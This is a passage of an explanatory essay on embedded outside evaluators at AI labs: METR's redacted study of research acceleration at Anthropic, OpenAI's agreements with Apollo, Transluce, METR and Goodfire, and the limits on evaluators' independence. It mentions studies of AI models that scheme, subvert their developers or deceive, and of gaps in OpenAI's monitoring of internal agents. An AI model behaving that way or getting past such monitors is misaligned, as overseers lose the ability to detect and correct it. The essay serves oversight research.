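METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows how hard that second condition is to meet. METR worked there from 12 August, before the September pledges, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models,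 which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

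Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. METR said that a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

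Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

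The redactions may have mattered less for the headline figure than for other conclusions. The public analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so the private evidence does not seem to have narrowed the range much. But readers have much less evidence about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, or whether a bottleneck will soon end it. Those questions bear more directly on whether AI will soon be able to improve itself with little human help.

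Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models responsibly, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk METR was studying. But labs could use the same argument to withhold almost anything they would prefer to keep from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material it really applies to.

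Access still allowed METR to learn and report something that outsiders could not have found. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, in which the company put its central estimate slightly under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it hid how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

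Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. One planned check covered how the company divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although METR found its access better than expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

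One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These are sensible precautions, but such conflicts can easily arise when few people have the necessary skills and labs want to hire them.

### The agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The company also set out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the timing of publication.

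Apollo's agreement gives it the most time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including some saved partway through training, as well as training data, monitoring records and access to relevant researchers.

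Apollo seems to have had a large part in choosing these questions. On 1 October, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it had listed four claims that any developer should be able to make about its models, and the OpenAI assessment covers the same four. Apollo may not have chosen them alone, because it had already worked with OpenAI on scheming, including the joint study of anti-scheming training. If OpenAI still uses that training, Apollo may also have to judge the effects of a method it helped to test and promote.

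Transluce has a narrower task and less time. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce reviews how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve the participating staff. It doesn't pay them, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

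METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and that OpenAI says it then repaired weaknesses affecting its working systems. METR has not verified the repairs.

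Goodfire's role is closer to development than evaluation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do valuable safety work, but it should not be counted as a fourth independent evaluator of OpenAI.

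The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | Six people | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, training records and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
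| Choice of question | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic dropped one planned check | Matches four claims that Apollo had already published | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused statements limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

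The ban Apollo obtained on redacting findings for being unfavourable is valuable but hard to enforce. If a result is both embarrassing and confidential, OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

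Transluce can get around some of the restrictions by going to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will give the committee the full report and can take disputes to it directly. The committee has authority over the company, so in IKT terms, giving it the evidence may do more to change practice than publishing would. Outsiders will still not learn what the committee read unless OpenAI or the committee tells them.

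### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the employees' messaging system. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find what they have overlooked. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. This rule may be especially harmful because an employee with a serious concern could be the one who least wants the company to know about the conversation.

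Some of the criticism came from three employees who had worked on safety at OpenAI before it fired them. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access of employees and are not "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knew from experience how OpenAI dealt with evaluators, though as a dismissed employee he may well resent the company.

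Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's willingness to let them in without being legally required to. He found it plausible that the programme met OpenAI's commitment under the White House Accord, but not that it met Altman's promise. OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the promise, which he thought made this look like a retreat, though he hoped the pilot would lead to something better.

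OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a process for confirming what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

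The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is also weaker than it sounds. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce plans to describe its terms using the Forum's existing standard, AEF-1. The industry has not agreed to follow these, but OpenAI could have followed them.

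Even with narrow access, Transluce can learn a good deal about particular alignment tests by reading them and running its own, provided that OpenAI has not selected unusually good ones. But six weeks is a short time to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. The embedded researchers in Torbay needed six to twelve months to become fully effective, although they were studying a whole health system rather than a defined set of tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the pilot could be more useful as preparation for it than for its own conclusions.

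### Why it matters to disclose what a lab withheld

All three evaluators in the table are allowed to tell readers something about what the lab withheld. This can greatly change what readers should conclude when they see no report.

Suppose the chance that a model has a serious problem is 30%, and that assessments are always accurate. A lab always publishes a good result, but suppresses a bad one half the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a problem after silence:

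P(problem | silence) = P(silence | problem) × P(problem) / P(silence)

If readers know that an assessment took place and the lab stays silent, they can conclude that there is a problem, because the lab would have published a good result. The chance of silence is 0.5 if there is a problem and zero if there is not, so the formula gives 0.15 / 0.15, or 100%.

Now suppose readers know only that labs assess half of their models, whether or not the model has a problem. A missing report may then mean that nobody assessed the model. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have a problem. Labs do not assess 150 of these and suppress the results for another 75, which leaves 225 without a report. Of the 700 models without a problem, labs do not assess 350, so these have no report either. The chance that a model without a report has a problem is therefore 225 / 575, or 39%. Readers who started at 30% have learned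 very little, and they cannot tell a lab that suppressed a bad result from one that never commissioned an assessment.

Labs also have innocent reasons to withhold good results, such as protecting trade secrets. If they withhold a fifth of their good results, the chance of a problem is 52% when a lab publishes nothing after a known assessment, and 35% when it publishes nothing and readers don't know whether an assessment took place. Disclosing that an assessment took place is still informative, but it no longer lets readers tell for certain whether there is a problem. An evaluator can help further by explaining whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

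OpenAI bans publishing results from internal-only models, so Transluce must withhold good and bad results alike, and readers who see nothing should keep their estimate at 30%. This is less misleading than selective suppression, but it leaves the public uninformed about models that may be more capable than any available to them.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI would automate research, Anthropic could veto the whole review. But METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so if none had appeared, people would have had reason to ask why. METR used different terms for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. It is somewhat reassuring that these four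 stayed, but under such terms readers cannot normally tell whether another company joined and then left.

### METR's dependence on the labs

METR says in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it offered the silent exit partly because it needs good relations with labs. The report is unusually frank about how those relationships affected METR's work. They influenced the study's design and smaller decisions, such as how strongly METR resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities.

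Each of these decisions might be reasonable alone. For example, a careful evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend. But METR describes this restraint only for unflattering claims, and a lab's critics would have no reason to hold those to a stricter standard than flattering ones. Comparisons between labs would also be useful to governments, customers and investors, and they are the sort of thing a lab with weaker safeguards would most like to avoid.

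METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these influences. Its review of Anthropic's February report, published the same month, offers some support for this. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, even though Anthropic could still have vetoed the review's publication.

METR criticized Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and how Anthropic reported the results. The most reassuring answer available was that the model was "unlikely" to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the risk could still have been very substantial. Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the employees whose answers suggested less risk. One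 of the five never directly answered the question, so METR found it inaccurate for Anthropic to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. Six months later, METR found a much smaller speedup of this kind at Anthropic in its own assessment.

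Still, the review did not severely test METR's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating research. Anthropic therefore had to accept criticism of its evidence, but not of its decision to release the model. Anthropic saw METR's list of disagreements and a draft before publication, and METR removed two objections from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic made no redactions. A lab might react differently to a review that concluded a model was too dangerous to use.

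The November review of Anthropic's next risk report came somewhat closer to that. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal reading of the evidence and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

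These published disagreements suggest that METR will criticise labs that give it access. They cannot show what METR would have written if its access had not been at stake, and the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that it would have made some different choices. METR also disclosed in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Michael Wagner called the Meta election studies "independence by permission", and the phrase applies here too, although METR has more freedom over its conclusions than over its evidence.

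Money is a smaller part of the problem. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but labs also give it access to their models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Operational independence is hard for an organisation whose work is studying private systems at a few labs.

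Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners have a regulator's authority and do not need the bank's goodwill to return. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the redacted evidence without making it public. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
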